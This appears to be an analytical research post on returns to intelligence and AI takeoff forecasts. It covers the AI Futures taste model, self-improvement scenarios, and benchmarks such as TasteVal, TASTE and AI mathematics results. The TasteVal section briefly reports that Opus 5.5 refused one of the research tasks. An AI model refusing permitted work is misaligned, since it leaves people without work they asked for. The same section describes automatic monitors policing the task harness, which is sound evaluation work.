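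The theory of superconductivity, for which John Bardeen shared his second Nobel Prize, is a better case for high returns to intelligence. Physicists had known since 1911 that some metals lose all electrical resistance when very cold. The puzzle was famous, and Felix Bloch, Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman were among those who failed to solve it before Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer did in 1957. Neither neglect nor a lack of talented rivals can explain the delay. But physicists learned only in 1950 that the temperature at which resistance disappears depends on the weight of the atoms, which was an important clue, so more skill might have shortened the delay by closer to seven years than forty-six.

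## Converting differences between researchers into a forecast for AI

Forecasters who expect smarter AI to speed up research usually start by estimating how much more a top researcher achieves than an ordinary one with the same resources. They then place AI systems on that scale and extend it upwards. The career data can test the first estimate, because $Q$ measures a similar kind of difference between researchers.

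### Research taste as a number

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, built the most explicit version of this method. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) covers research on AI software, where a system that helps to design its successors could start a feedback loop. The group gives research taste a number, which is the value a researcher gets from each experiment, and sets the median researcher's taste at 1. Taste follows a log-normal curve. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations up, has a taste of 3.70. For someone $z$ standard deviations above the median,

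$$T = 3.70^{\,z/3.1},$$

so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

An AI's place on this scale depends on its *effective compute* $E$, the computing power that developers would need to train an equally good system with today's methods. Each tenfold rise in $E$ moves the AI up by a fixed number of human standard deviations. Research effort $R$ is then taste times experiment throughput $X$:

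$$R = T \times X, \qquad X = \left[\alpha\,C^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

$C$ stands for the computing power available for experiments and $L$ for coding work, whether people or AIs do it. The share $\alpha$ sets how much each input matters. Both inputs have diminishing returns, so ten times the computing power raises $C$ only 4.5-fold, and a hundred times as many coders raise $L$ only tenfold. Because the median estimate of $\rho$ is negative (−0.155), no number of coders can push $X$ above a ceiling set by the computing power. Taste has no such ceiling because it multiplies throughput. In this model, $T$ therefore measures the returns to intelligence.

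Effort improves the efficiency $S$ of AI software according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{\,1-\beta}\,R,$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find. With the median value of about 0.315, each doubling of $S$ means that researchers need 24% more effort to keep up the same percentage growth. Effective compute is the computing power used for training multiplied by $S$, so better software raises $E$, and a higher $E$ raises the AI's taste.

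The AI replaces human researchers as it passes them, and the company's taste is the average across the AI and the researchers who remain. The average of the human curve is 1.09, so an AI at the 99.9th percentile would multiply the company's taste by about 3.4. One reader objected that a laboratory's best people contribute more than an average reflects, because they choose directions for everybody else. The forecasters agreed that a different way of averaging might be better. That change would shrink the gain from AI, because a laboratory that already follows its best people benefits less from copies of them. If such a laboratory's taste is already 2, copies of the top researcher would multiply it by only 1.85.

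The human evidence for the scale is thin. The forecasters cite a survey with 12 responses, to be taken "with a huge grain of salt". They compared how steeply taste rises per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top researcher with how steeply it rises from the median researcher to the top. The two slopes are equal if each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. The median ratio of the slopes was 1.01 if the top researcher is taken to be the best of 1,000 people and 0.95 if the best of 100. The answers therefore fit the shape of the curve within the human range, but they are opinions about researchers rather than measurements of what their experiments produced.

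### Whether the gains feed themselves

Suppose that coding and computing power stay fixed and only taste improves. Let $m$ be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Effort then grows as $S^m$, and the growth rate of software as $S^{m-\beta}$. If $m$ is greater than $\beta$, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and progress speeds up without any outside help. The forecasters call this a *taste-only singularity*. The time that each doubling of taste takes, as a multiple of the time for the previous one, is

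$$b = 2^{\,\beta/m-1}.$$

In the median case $m$ is 0.248, which is below $\beta$, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before, and ten doublings take some 26 times as long as the first. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the last, any number of doublings would fit into ten times the length of the first, until some limit stopped them. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether doublings speed up or slow down, and the forecasters are unsure which will happen. Doublings speed up in 38% of their simulations.

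Superintelligence is still possible with slower doublings, because computing power keeps growing and AI coders help. The median simulated run takes five years to get from full automation of coding to superintelligence, defined here as an AI whose lead over the best humans is about twice their lead over the median professional in nearly all cognitive tasks.

### Checking the taste scale against careers

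$m$ is proportional to the number of human standard deviations an AI climbs for a given rise in effective compute, multiplied by the logarithm of the value of each standard deviation. The career data bear on the second factor. Among physicists, the logarithm of $Q$ has a variance of 0.21, which puts the 99.9th-percentile physicist at about 4.1 times the median. This estimate is based on thousands of careers and is close to the 3.70 obtained from 12 opinions.

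The two numbers measure different things, though. $Q$ is based on citations per paper, and a paper may rest on one experiment or a hundred. Citations may also understate differences in value. If a paper with twice the citations were worth four times as much, the physicist at the 99.9th percentile would produce 17 times as much value per paper as the median one. Sinatra and colleagues also studied physicists whose careers had lasted 20 years, while the AI Futures scale describes the staff of a leading AI company. The agreement makes 3.70 a reasonable guess but does not confirm it.

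Accounting for a scientist's position, by contrast, lowers the estimate. If position explains half of the log variance in $Q$, the standard deviation due to skill falls from 0.46 to 0.32, and the ratio falls from 4.1 to about 2.7. Half is a pessimistic assumption, because the experiments on recognition supported about a tenth, which would lower the ratio only to 3.8.

A modest change in the ratio matters because the forecast is close to the line between slowing and accelerating. In August 2026, after seeing early results from a test of AI systems' taste, the forecasters revised their parameters in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Eli Lifland raised the top researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4 and the rate at which AI climbs the human scale from 2.1 to 2.3. Brendan Halstead chose 4.35 and 2.69. Daniel Kokotajlo already had 4 and 3 and kept them. The table gives $b$ for each pair, assuming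 that the climbing rate was already 2.1 in December 2025 and that $\beta$ has not changed. The last column uses the same parameters with the pessimistic assumption about position.

| Parameters | Taste at the 99.9th percentile | Change in length from one doubling to the next | The same, if half of the log variance in taste is position |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, median case | 3.70 | 20% longer | 74% longer |
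| Lifland, August 2026 | 4 | 7% longer | 46% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 4.35 | 8% shorter | 19% longer |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 4 | 11% shorter | 14% longer |

With Halstead's or Kokotajlo's parameters, the gains sustain themselves if taste is all skill and fade if half of it is position. Whether to correct for position depends on how people estimate taste. Someone who judges a colleague by a run of successful projects may be crediting her with the computing budget and assistants that came with her job. Someone who asks how much better her experiments would be on an equal budget has already removed most of that advantage. The forecasters define taste in the second way, but it is hard to know how well anyone can separate skill from position from memory.

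### Beyond the best human

The scale also has to extend past any person. The forecasters define a *superintelligent AI researcher* as one whose lead over the best human researcher on the project is twice that researcher's lead over the median. If the best human is three standard deviations above the median, the AI is nine above it. Each three standard deviations multiplies the result by 3.70, so nine multiply it by about 50. With the ratio of 2.7, they multiply it by about 20.

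No human record can test either number, because on a bell curve the best of everyone who has ever lived would be less than seven standard deviations above the middle. Within the range researchers have tested, the evidence suggests that achievement keeps rising with ability, since 13-year-olds with scores in the top 1 in 10,000 went on to achieve more than others in the top 1%. But this relationship may weaken at higher levels. The Q-model's bell curves predicted about 30 double Nobel laureates when extended to one paper in a million, and there have been four.

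The curve should also bend because taste helps by avoiding wasted experiments, and the gain from that is limited. If an ordinary researcher wastes nine experiments out of ten, choosing perfectly can multiply her results by ten at most, unless better taste also finds kinds of experiment that she would never have considered. The AI Futures Model therefore puts an upper limit on taste, and the factor of 50 is the rule's result before that limit applies. The forecasters regard the exponential curve as a good approximation only around the human range.

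### Two forecasts that rely less on human differences

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), written by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden for the research organisation Forethought, approaches the same question differently, starting from how quickly developers have learned to get the same performance from less computing power. The key quantity is the return to software research, $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research input doubles. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) had framed the whole question as whether $r$ is above or below one.

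In the AI Futures Model, the ratio $m/\beta$ plays the same role as $r$. It is 0.79 in the median case of December 2025, so progress slows. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate of $r$ is about 1.2, which would make each doubling 11% shorter than the last. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in under one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

The two models also treat intelligence differently. Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into an equivalent number of extra workers in parallel, while the AI Futures forecasters consider quality of taste the more natural unit. The choice matters a great deal under the AI Futures equations, because throughput rises at most with the square root of the number of coders. Matching a 3.70-fold gain in taste would take at least 14 times as many coders, and if computing power were scarce enough, no number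 of coders could match it. By contrast, Amodei's doubts about the advantage of a "Machine God" in effect assume that numbers can substitute for quality in at least some areas.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued for quality in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), using evidence other than differences between scientists. His main case was the evolution of the human brain. Our ancestors' brains roughly quadrupled in size after their line split from the chimpanzees', and Yudkowsky reasoned that natural selection would not have kept favoring larger brains if each increase had brought much less benefit than the last. He also discussed a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet.

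Both examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The gains from a larger brain came in survival and reproduction, and language and culture account for much of what people can do that chimpanzees cannot. In the chess game, strong young players advised the crowd, and Kasparov needed 62 moves to win and said he had never put so much effort into a game. The crowd lost, but it played far better than its average member would have. Yudkowsky's argument does give a reason to think that returns did not collapse over a much wider range of intelligence than the one between a median physicist and a great one, but it gives no number to replace 3.70 in a forecast.

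### The revision of November 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in November 2026 because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding progress up 1.7 times, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by then.

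All the forecasters now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. The term means an AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish, had given even odds of one before 2029. The forecasters put the chance of an AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

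Lifland and colleagues did not build a new model of how taste works. One of their methods keeps the old equations and parameter ranges but discards every simulated future that does not match the 1.7. In the remaining futures, the median date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027, and AI typically had the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because AI's contribution had then been growing more slowly than in most of the remaining futures. A simpler method extends the recent pace of progress in a straight line until AI taste reaches the top of the human range, and gives July or September 2027. Extending researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

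The straight-line forecast date depends mainly on how many standard deviations separate an AI from the best human and how many the AI gains per year. Both stay the same whether those standard deviations correspond to a factor of 3.70 or 2.7, so the date depends very little on how much better top researchers are than ordinary ones. That ratio matters after the AI arrives, because it determines how much faster research then goes. For estimating the date, direct measurements of AI have largely replaced data on human careers.

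Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been too slow but could not settle on one, which is a reason for caution about dates from the same equations with different filters. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agreed with the direction of the change, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half. He added that small changes in an accelerating trend can shift its dates a great deal.

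### Why luck need not slow AI down

The AI Futures equations reasonably leave out luck, even though it accounts for 82% of the variance in physics papers' log citations. Taste in these equations means the average value of an experiment, and good and bad luck average out over thousands of experiments. Luck makes a researcher's skill hard to see in one career without making that skill less valuable.

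Luck can even favour whoever can make many attempts. Suppose that a scientist makes $n$ attempts, each with the luck of the Q-model, whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.96. The typical best result, meaning the one that she beats half of the time, lies

$$z_n = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(2^{-1/n}\right)$$

standard deviations above the middle, where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a percentile into standard deviations on a bell curve. For 30 attempts $z_n$ is 2.0, and for 3,000 it is 3.5. The extra 1.5 standard deviations of luck multiply the best result by 4.3. Three standard deviations of $Q$ multiply it by 4.0. An AI with an ordinary physicist's $Q$ that completes 3,000 projects should therefore produce a best paper about as good as the best of 30 from one of the top physicists in a thousand.

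This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but attempts by thousands of copies of one AI system may not be. Copies that read the same literature and have the same habits may pick similar problems and overlook the same ones. If half of the variance in log luck is common to all the copies, going from 30 attempts to 3,000 improves the best result by a factor of 2.8 instead of 4.3. A laboratory could recover some of the difference by assigning its copies to different problems.

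The AI also has to identify which attempt succeeded. Suppose that it ranks its 3,000 results with a judgement that correlates 0.5 with their true value, on a logarithmic scale. The result it ranks highest will be 3.5 standard deviations above the mean in apparent value, but on average only about 1.75 above it in true value. That is worse than the best of 30 attempts judged perfectly. The judgement needs a correlation of about 0.57 to match those 30 attempts, so making a hundred times as many attempts can bring no gain if the AI judges them poorly.

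Checking is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a proof or a test shows whether an answer is right. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel cites AI's progress in fields with such checks as one reason he expects it to automate AI research within a few years. In AI research, a training run produces a score quickly, but a small run can mislead. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), by James Tillman and Davidson, discusses breakthroughs that help only at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An automated researcher with a small budget might test such an idea, see no benefit and discard it. In biology, checking a promising drug often requires a trial that lasts years.

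### What else research has to wait for

Amodei gives five constraints that keep his forecast for biology at a tenfold speed-up. The outside world moves at its own speed. Data may be missing, as for particle physicists, who have plenty of ingenuity but need results from larger accelerators. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. People impose limits through laws, clinical trials and habits. Physical laws set absolute bounds, such as the speed of light. He argues that the first four will greatly limit what intelligence can do at first, but that it will get around them over time, for instance by replacing slow animal experiments with faster ones on cells.

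A short calculation shows how tight the first limit is. If a fraction $s$ of a project's time is waiting that no one can shorten, and AI does the rest $k$ times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}.$$

If waiting takes up half of research time, even instant thinking would only double the pace. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if waiting takes up no more than a tenth of that time.

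Better taste partly escapes this limit because it reduces the number of experiments, and so the waiting. In the same project, where half the time is waiting, a researcher whose experiments are each worth 3.70 times as much would need proportionately fewer of them, so the waiting would shrink 3.7-fold. With instant thinking as well, the project would go 7.4 times faster, compared with twice as fast from instant thinking alone. With a ratio of 2.7, it would go 5.4 times faster. These figures assume that experiments run one after another and that their value adds up. Where a laboratory could already run many experiments side by side, fewer of them would save money more than time. Even so, a forecast for biology depends on whether AI brings better choices or only quicker work.

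Research on AI software doesn't have to wait for animal experiments, so sceptics of a fast takeoff there point to limits on computing power. The AI Futures forecasters take this seriously. Their 90% interval for the rate of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201, and that wide range is one of the main sources of uncertainty in their forecast. Eth and Davidson consider two further obstacles. Discovering better algorithms may require fast-growing computing power, and training each new system takes time. The August revision of the AI Futures Model added training time, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

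Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff have several replies. Lifland thinks a company with vast amounts of AI labour would move to research that needs less computing power, and he shortens his forecasts partly for that reason. A skilled researcher may also get the same answer from a smaller experiment, which would count as better taste in this model. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's report on Anthropic found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

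METR's finding is the best evidence on the question, but it covers a speed-up of only about two, and a limit set by computing power can be hard to notice at that level. Suppose that today's throughput is 1 and that computing power caps it at 10. With $\rho$ at −0.155, a hundred times as many coders would raise throughput to 1.8, and ten thousand times as many to only 2.9. A company on this curve would see steady gains from more AI labour, with no point at which they abruptly stopped. Each gain would cost far more than the last, but the owners might find every one of them worth paying for.

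On the same curve, raising taste from the company's average to the level of its best researcher would more than triple research effort without extra coders or computing power. To reach a tenfold rise in effort, experiment throughput would then have to grow about threefold. That would take roughly ten thousand times as many coders, or about five and a half times the computing power with coding work growing to match. So taste within the human range could supply about half of a tenfold speed-up, measured in doublings, and the rest would have to come from more experiments.

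## Checking the forecast against what AI systems have done

Researchers can give an AI system the same problem six times, with the same budget each time and no memory of earlier attempts. This lets them measure its research taste directly instead of inferring it from a career, as they must with a human biologist.

### Choosing experiments on a fixed budget

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well a researcher designs experiments and learns from them once somebody else has picked the problem, which is one part of taste. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks and keep them secret so that no model can train on the answers. They published one example that isn't part of the test. In it, the researcher gets about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million to train a small language model, which then has to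 predict clean text in all nine. Every language counts equally, although the pool holds 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese and 12 million of Zulu.

The design gives the jobs of choosing experiments and carrying them out to different agents. The Researcher, a person or an AI model, describes an experiment in ordinary words and never sees the code. The Coder programs the experiment, runs it on a single H100 (a chip for training AI) and reports the numbers. The Coder is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gets no hint of whether the Researcher is human. One automatic monitor rejects descriptions that specify code or leave research decisions to the Coder, and another sends back reports in which the Coder interprets the results. Every Researcher has 40 hours of computing and 120 hours of elapsed time. All Researchers therefore have the same staff, equipment and money, which are hard to separate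 from skill in a human career.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the baseline. The other scores are ratios of computing times. If the best expert used 40 hours of computing to reach a result that a model reached in 20, the model's *compute multiplier* is 2. Most models attempted every task six times.

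| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score, with the best expert at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best expert, and its average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert's, including salary. It refused one task, but scoring everybody on the other seven gives almost the same figure, 2.25. The intervals are wide mainly because the multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Splitting the work between two agents seems to have made little difference, since Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 instead of 0.84 when it did both jobs itself.

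The last column shows a much smaller lead. Opus 5.5's final improvement over a naive starting solution was only 14% larger than the best expert's. Progress on these tasks slows over time, so a slightly better result can take many more hours of computing. The first column is the relevant one for the AI Futures equations, where taste multiplies the pace of research, while the second is more useful for judging the quality of the finished product.

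#### Skill or chance in repeated runs

Amodei's evidence for skill was that the same people succeed repeatedly. TasteVal tests each model repeatedly, but not each person. The models' ranking hardly changes when Jaffe and Sherburn cut the budget from 40 hours to 10. A line fitted to the logarithms of the leading models' multipliers, with one break in December 2025, explains 96% of the variation among them. Luck can't produce that pattern over more than 40 runs per model, but it could explain the order of the top three, whose intervals overlap heavily.

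Each expert made only one attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn found a large variance among the experts, but single attempts can't show how much of it came from skill and how much from a lucky first idea. In the strongest human runs, the experts allowed for luck by first measuring how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignoring any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated anything. After re-running 24 experiments nine times each, Jaffe and Sherburn estimated that even someone who knew an experiment's true average result would mispredict a single result by at least a fifth of the usual change from one experiment to the next.

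Taking the best of about three attempts per task also puts the human baseline well above a typical expert. The best of three draws from a bell curve is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the middle. If experts' efficiency varies as much as the AI Futures Model assumes, by a factor of about 1.5 per standard deviation, then Opus 5.5 is about 2.8 standard deviations above the middle expert and 3.3 times as efficient. That is close to the factor of 3.70 that the forecasters gave the top researcher in a thousand. If luck spread the human attempts out further, Opus 5.5's lead over a typical attempt is larger.

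The most direct evidence on returns to intelligence comes from varying how long one model thinks on a fixed computing budget. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its low-effort setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Forcing it to keep thinking while experiments ran added roughly another 38%, though that gain could be due to chance. The model then wrote down numerical predictions, set conditions for abandoning an experiment and read much more of the literature. More thinking can substitute for experiments, at least over this range.

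#### How far the result carries over

The tasks are easier than most research because a fast and reliable score shows whether each experiment helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule in four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The lower figure understates the model's ability, since the experts it was compared with had seen their scores, and with only four tasks the drop could be chance.

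The models and the experts also showed little originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model with web access classify 540 of the AI submissions by novelty, and it found none with a component missing from the literature, nor did the experts' submissions have any. Nearly three-quarters of the experts' submissions combined published methods in a new way, as did most of the models' better ones. The same scheme might well class a major discovery like optogenetics as a combination, since it began when people put a known protein from an alga into neurons.

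The speed of improvement has the largest effect on the forecast. The leading models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months (interval 1.7 to 5.0) since then. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new rate into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's August parameters, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. In the formula for taste doublings, each doubling now takes about 30% less time than the one before, instead of 11% less.

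This calculation assumes that skill at choosing problems, which TasteVal leaves out, improves as fast as skill at choosing experiments. The data are also consistent with no change from Kokotajlo's earlier assumption that the multiplier doubles about every 8 points on a general index of AI capability. The estimate is 4.6 points, but the interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8. The final scores have doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no acceleration.

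### Experts who disagree about good ideas

Choosing the problem is closer to what people admire in repeat discoverers, but it is harder to test because nobody can run every proposal to see which was best. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic, used the opinions of experienced researchers as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question.

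The researchers' first opinions about which of two proposals was better agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each person with the two from the other discussion, so persuasion could not create the agreement. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only where the researcher reported strong confidence. It rose further when the scores also had to differ by at least two points, and the benchmark consists of the 92 pairs of proposals left after this filtering. Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy on it at 77%.

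The best model, Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, and almost all the others scored within the margin of error of chance. A reader objected in the comments on *TASTE* that the researchers had been allowed to discuss their judgements while the models had not, and that the researchers had done no better than chance before the discussion. The reply accepted both points but argued that giving a model more time to reason is the fairer equivalent. Extra reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%. Many of its remaining errors came from 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. It scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 right. The models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question better, although they had been told to ignore that.

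To see what 53% means, suppose that each researcher's opinion is the proposal's real quality plus a personal error, both following bell curves. If two people's opinions have a correlation of $r$, they agree about a pair with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

Agreement of 53% gives an $r$ of about 0.09, so about 9% of the variance in the researchers' first opinions comes from what they have in common. A single opinion would then correlate at only about 0.3 with real quality, and ten people's opinions would have to be averaged before half the variance in the average reflected anything they share. The sample is small enough that $r$ could be zero or as high as 0.25.

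Low agreement is not evidence that no one has taste, though. Suppose that in a group of ten researchers, one picks the better proposal 90% of the time and the other nine guess. Any two of them will agree half the time on average, because at least one of them is guessing. A test of agreement therefore can't detect a rare skill, and the theory that a few people make most of the discoveries is about a rare skill.

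Judging by the discussion transcripts, the disagreements also had more ordinary causes. About 37% came from misread proposals, confusing text, doubt about how fully a proposal had to answer the question, or ignorance of earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, which an experiment could settle. Only 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and ease differently, which is closer to taste in the everyday sense. Opus 4.6 had also discarded its weaker proposals before anyone saw them, and narrowing the range of quality in this way lowers agreement.

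The result is still a reason for caution about the 12 opinions behind the value of 3.70. If researchers can hardly agree on which of two written proposals is better, they probably judge their colleagues' taste by the results of those colleagues' projects, which depend partly on luck.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on the concrete approaches. This test rewards predicting what a field will do next, so a scientist who saw something everybody else was missing would also get a low score.

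### Four thousand problems in mathematics

In mathematics, nobody has to wait for an experiment. But a high number of successes could come from many attempts, good attempts, or both, so we also need to know how many attempts failed. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions that had taken about $2,000 worth of tokens to find, but didn't report how many problems the model had failed to solve. A commenter on Understanding AI guessed that such results were at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI had tried.

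OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the October release contained 722 papers on 372 of them, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). About 63% of the 372 results are complete solutions, and another 27% settle special cases. So about 9% of the 4,000 problems yielded a result and 6% a full solution. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14. A complete proof in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, accompanied 42% of the results. Most of the results each came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

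Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. There were about eleven attempts per result, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, the total was $1,000 to $11,000. That is still far less than a mathematician's salary for the months such a problem usually takes.

The number of results depends on the number of attempts, since at this rate a hundred problems would have yielded nine results instead of 372. The success rate is a better guide to ability, and it can be compared with the record of earlier attempts. If $n$ serious attempts at a problem have failed and nothing else is known about it, the forecast from Pólya's urn gives the next equally good attempt a $1/(n+2)$ chance of success. A newcomer no better than earlier mathematicians would therefore succeed 9% of the time if about nine attempts had failed on each problem, and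 would solve 6% completely if about 15 had failed. A 9% success rate would be unimpressive on obscure questions that three people had looked at. Many more people have failed to solve famous problems, and they spent far longer than the three hours or so of computing that the model typically used.

The model did particularly well on famous problems. Its results cover 90 of the 500 problems on an AI-compiled list of the top open problems in mathematics, a rate of at least 18%, twice its average. The rate on these problems should have been lower if the model had succeeded only by trying questions that mathematicians had neglected. Some of the gap may reflect extra effort. The most striking result was the first proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a whole strip of the region where they might lie. It did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues assume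 that it took much more computing.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, writes that within a few months AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems. In November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models. Brute searching explains few of OpenAI's results. It works best for counterexamples, since a single hit among millions of tries settles the question. Yet counterexamples make up only 21% of the results. Most are general proofs, which nobody can get by trying one example after another.

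This ability may owe more to breadth than to deeper reasoning. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recalls the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and keep reusing them. His own trick, replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. The proof about the zeta function likewise describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Some people may make repeated discoveries because they have a good trick that their rivals lack. A model that has learned everyone's tricks has this advantage in every field, even if it uses none of them better than the best specialist does.

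#### Record elliptic curves

The search for record elliptic curves is a different case because its goal is to find examples instead of a proof. An elliptic curve is an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 - 2$, which $x = 3$ and $y = 5$ solve. Mathematicians can generate infinitely many other solutions in fractions from that one. The *rank* of a curve is the number of independent solutions of this kind they need to start with, and curves of very high rank are extremely hard to find.

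Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* reports that an AI found curves of rank 30 and 31, and that people had needed 18 years for their last advance. Bischoff's *Anthropic's AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that Anthropic's model Claude beat the record in days.

The drop from 18 years to a few days could reflect greater ability, more computing, better programming or more people interested in the problem, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed. A new record also does little to settle the main question, which is whether the rank has an upper limit. Counting each record curve as a discovery would credit AI with two, although both may have come from the same search.

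### Hypotheses waiting for a laboratory

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks whose results usually take less than ten minutes to score. In biology, where an experiment can take months, an AI that proposes hypotheses quickly may only lengthen the queue of experiments waiting to be run.

A longer list of hypotheses can still help if the laboratory chooses well from it. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year, and AI raises the number it has to choose from to 30. If the hypotheses vary in value as much as physics papers vary through luck, perfect judgement would make the typical tested hypothesis nearly three times as valuable as before. If the laboratory's judgements instead have a correlation of 0.3 with the hypotheses' value, as the researchers' first opinions in TASTE seem to have with quality, the gain would be about 40%.
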